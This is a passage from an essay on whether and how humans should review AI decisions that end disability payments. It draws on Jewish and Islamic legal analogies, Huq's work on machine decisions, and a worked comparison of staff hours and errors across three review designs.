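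Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, applies the idea of intention to AI more directly. He calls for a moral vision of AI rooted in intention, which he also requires of anyone who leads prayer. But a prayer without intention is invalid, whereas the payments would still have stopped if an agency had never thought about why it was using AI, even though it would have acted badly.

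### Intended decisions that are wrong

If the aim is to protect claimants, it seems odd to begin by asking what an official thought or intended. A minister could study the program closely, intend all 10,000 closures and still be wrong about every one, while a program that nobody thinks about could make fewer mistakes.

Jewish law judges the act of slaughter separately from the condition of the animal. A correctly slaughtered animal is still forbidden if an inspector finds certain injuries, such as a punctured lung. An agency that uses AI to decide claims likewise needs to know whose decision it was, so that claimants know who must answer for it. It also needs to know whether the decision was sound.

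Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, thinks the quality of a decision matters more than whether a human makes it. He considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for individual and reasoned treatment, and wider effects on society. He finds that none of them justifies a general right, and instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also cover due process, privacy and equality. In his words, the aim should be "better machines rather than their substitution with humans" (quoted in *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review).

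Huq thinks machines can make welfare decisions, because agencies make so many of them and have past cases to learn from. He excludes decisions that call for moral judgement, and those where there is no measurable indicator of what the agency wants to know. Disability decisions are only partly suited to machines. A program may predict well whether someone's test results will improve, but whether to expect a person in constant pain to look for work is partly a moral question.

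Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, and that this changes the nature of the decision. If the program measures recovery by counting hospital visits, it may predict the number of visits very accurately but be of little use for judging who can work. Somebody therefore has to decide what the program should measure, however well calibrated it is. Huq's own account allows for this, because he says that claims about a right to a human decision are really about when humans take part, not whether they do.

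### When a human decision costs lives

In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Huq recounts that the city went back to having people choose where to look, and they found far fewer defective pipes. Insisting on a human decision can be dangerous if the human is worse at the task.

Abraham similarly writes that human drivers kill hundreds of people a year in Israel, while a single death caused by a driverless car led to an outcry. Some people worry that nobody could stand trial for a machine's mistake, and he replies that saving lives may matter more.

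This is a very good argument against making a human approve each act, but a human can still set the car's priorities beforehand, as Nevins proposed. The American rabbi J. David Bleich, whom Grossman quotes, treats such programming as rescuing the potential victims of a future accident.

AbuTaleb and colleagues count preserving life among the chief aims of Islamic law and cite a maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits. But the maxim doesn't settle the matter, because an agency also causes harm if it rejects the more accurate method.

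Decisions about disability payments are easier than decisions in car crashes because the agency can usually wait. A month's delay costs the agency one payment if the recipient has recovered, but a recipient who has not recovered may lose her home if the payments stop. The agency could therefore let the AI continue payments by itself and require a human judgement only before ending them.

American law requires some checks on decisions in the claimant's favor. The Social Security Administration, which runs the federal disability programs, must review at least half of the state offices' decisions to award disability benefits. It must also review as many of their decisions to continue payments as it needs to keep those decisions accurate. These checks mainly protect the agency from paying people who don't qualify.

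### Employees have minds too

The law treats caseworkers' decisions as the agency's even though caseworkers have minds of their own. A sufficiently intelligent AI might therefore also be able to carry out the agency's purpose, although Frank's defence of machine-made matzah, which relied on the machine having no mind, might suggest otherwise.

Jewish law attributes some acts of employees to their employers in the same way, treating the worker's hand as an extension of the employer's. According to Nevins, the nineteenth-century rabbi Shneur Zalman Fradkin explained that non-Jews may conduct business for a Jew but may not complete a commandment for him. The worker has a mind in both cases, so having a mind does not by itself prevent attribution. Whether the act is attributed to the employer depends on what the act is meant to accomplish under the law.

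Different rules govern payment for damage. In the Mishnah, the Sadducees, a rival Jewish group, ask why a man must pay for damage done by his ox but not by his slave. The rabbis answer that a slave has understanding and, if his master were liable, could burn a neighbour's grain to make him pay. Grossman suggests that the same reasoning might free the owner of a truly intelligent AI from liability. But he warns that nobody would then have an incentive to make AI safe, and notes that rabbis have sometimes imposed liability for practical reasons.

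The argument about spite doesn't fit the benefits program well. A slave had good reason to resent his master and could act on that resentment when nobody was watching, while the agency can test its program and switch it off. Nevins holds people liable for what today's machines do. He relies partly on Ravina, a Talmudic rabbi who held that a wrongdoer can shift liability to an agent only if the law also binds the agent.

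The comparison with employees shows that the agency can be responsible for a decision that an AI made, but such a decision may still differ from one an employee made. When a caseworker ends a payment, the agency is responsible, and the caseworker has also considered the claimant, or was supposed to. She can refuse to end the payment, and if she does end it, her manager can ask her why. If an AI replaces her, the agency is as responsible as before, but perhaps nobody has considered the claimant.

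### The three designs in numbers

Assume the AI is wrong in 5% of the 10,000 cases, so 500 people lose payments they should have kept. An official needs an hour to form a judgement about one person. She reverses 80% of the wrong closures she reviews, but also 4% of the correct ones.

If she has to click on every case, we assume that she approves 95% of them after a minute each and properly examines the other 5%, chosen roughly at random. This split is a guess, but it fits how rarely tired reviewers stop a bad proposal. If people can contest a closure, we assume that 60% of those who wrongly lost their payments do so, along with 10% of the others, which makes 1,250 contested cases.

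The table leaves out the time it takes to set the policy, which every design requires. The last row shows how long it would take to judge every case properly.

| Design | Staff hours a month | Wrong closures reversed | Correct closures reversed | People someone judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy set once and run automatically | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A click on every case | 658 | 20 | 19 | 500 |
| Human judgement on contested cases | 1,250 | 240 | 38 | 1,250 |
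| Human judgement on every case | 10,000 | 400 | 380 | 10,000 |

The clicks achieve very little. Officials sign 10,000 decisions but form a judgement about only 500 people, and they reverse almost as many correct closures as wrong ones. Huq gives a general warning in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* that individual appeals might increase the number of errors rather than reduce it. But a wrong closure is worse than a mistaken reversal, because it takes away a disabled person's income, while a mistaken reversal costs the agency money.

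Judging only contested cases catches twelve times as many wrong closures for about twice the hours, because claimants have information about themselves that the program lacks and use it to pick out the cases worth examining. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

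But 260 of the 500 people wrongly cut off still lose their payments, because 200 never contest and 60 contest and lose. If only 20% contested, officials would reverse 80 of the 500 closures. Some illnesses make it hard to open a letter, let alone answer it. In Psyche, Huq argues that letting students appeal individual grades tends to produce more regressive results than leaving the machine's grades alone, and disability appeals could easily have the same effect.

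The table also omits the claimants' time. The Social Security Administration's *Information Collection Request* estimates that its full disability review form takes 10 hours to complete, up from 8 in 2023. If contesting a closure took as long, the 1,250 people who did so would spend 12,500 hours on it, ten times as long as the staff. The Social Security Administration also spent $703 million in fiscal 2020 administering periodic medical reviews, including appeals by people whose payments it had stopped.

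The agency could also have its officials check the program. Suppose they spend 500 hours judging a random sample of 500 closures, and half of all wrong closures come from one fault, such as treating a missed appointment as a sign of recovery. They would find about ten closures caused by this fault. If the engineers then fixed it, the agency would avoid 250 wrong closures every month, slightly more than officials reverse by judging contested cases. Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision is meant to encourage such fixes, which help even people who would never have contested a closure.

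### Which requirement each design meets

The automatic policy can meet a requirement of standing if a statute specifies whose decision the program's output counts as. It can meet a requirement of intention, whether to act or to act for a purpose, only if one intention can cover many cases. The Islamic council's rule for an uninterrupted run of chickens would allow this. Ibn Uthaymeen's rule would probably cover only the people whose files were already waiting when the official set the policy. The policy would not meet a requirement of human force in each case, because the official does nothing once it starts.

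With the automatic policy, the agency gives up attention to the person who doesn't fit. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by how far they take account of the individual, how uncertain they are and how much harm they could do. Losing one's only income is a serious harm, so the agency would need a program that uses a lot of detail about each person and leaves uncertain cases to a human.

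An authorised official who clicks on every case meets a requirement of human force about as well as the slaughterer who pressed Siraj Desai's button once for each chicken. She also has the necessary standing and intends to close each case. But in 9,500 cases she has formed no view on whether the person can work, and being able to work is the law's reason for stopping the payments. If the agency had accepted a supplier's default settings and no official had ever chosen the policy, her click would also resemble a hunter's call to a dog that had already set off by itself.

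The official at the screen seems to complete the closure by clicking, so one could defend the click with Nevins's rule that a qualified person must begin and complete a ritual act. In the Talmud's example, though, the person receiving the food only has to take it from an elephant, which requires no judgement about anybody. The click also uses 658 hours of staff time and gives the public a misleading record of who considered what.

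Of the three designs, only judging contested cases reliably gives a person a human judgement of her own case when she asks for one. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court held that an algorithm's risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. If a similar rule applied to disability payments, this design would comply for the 1,250 people who contested, but not for the other 8,750, because the program's output would still be the deciding factor in their cases. The agency would be treating their silence as agreement, although some would be silent because they were ill.
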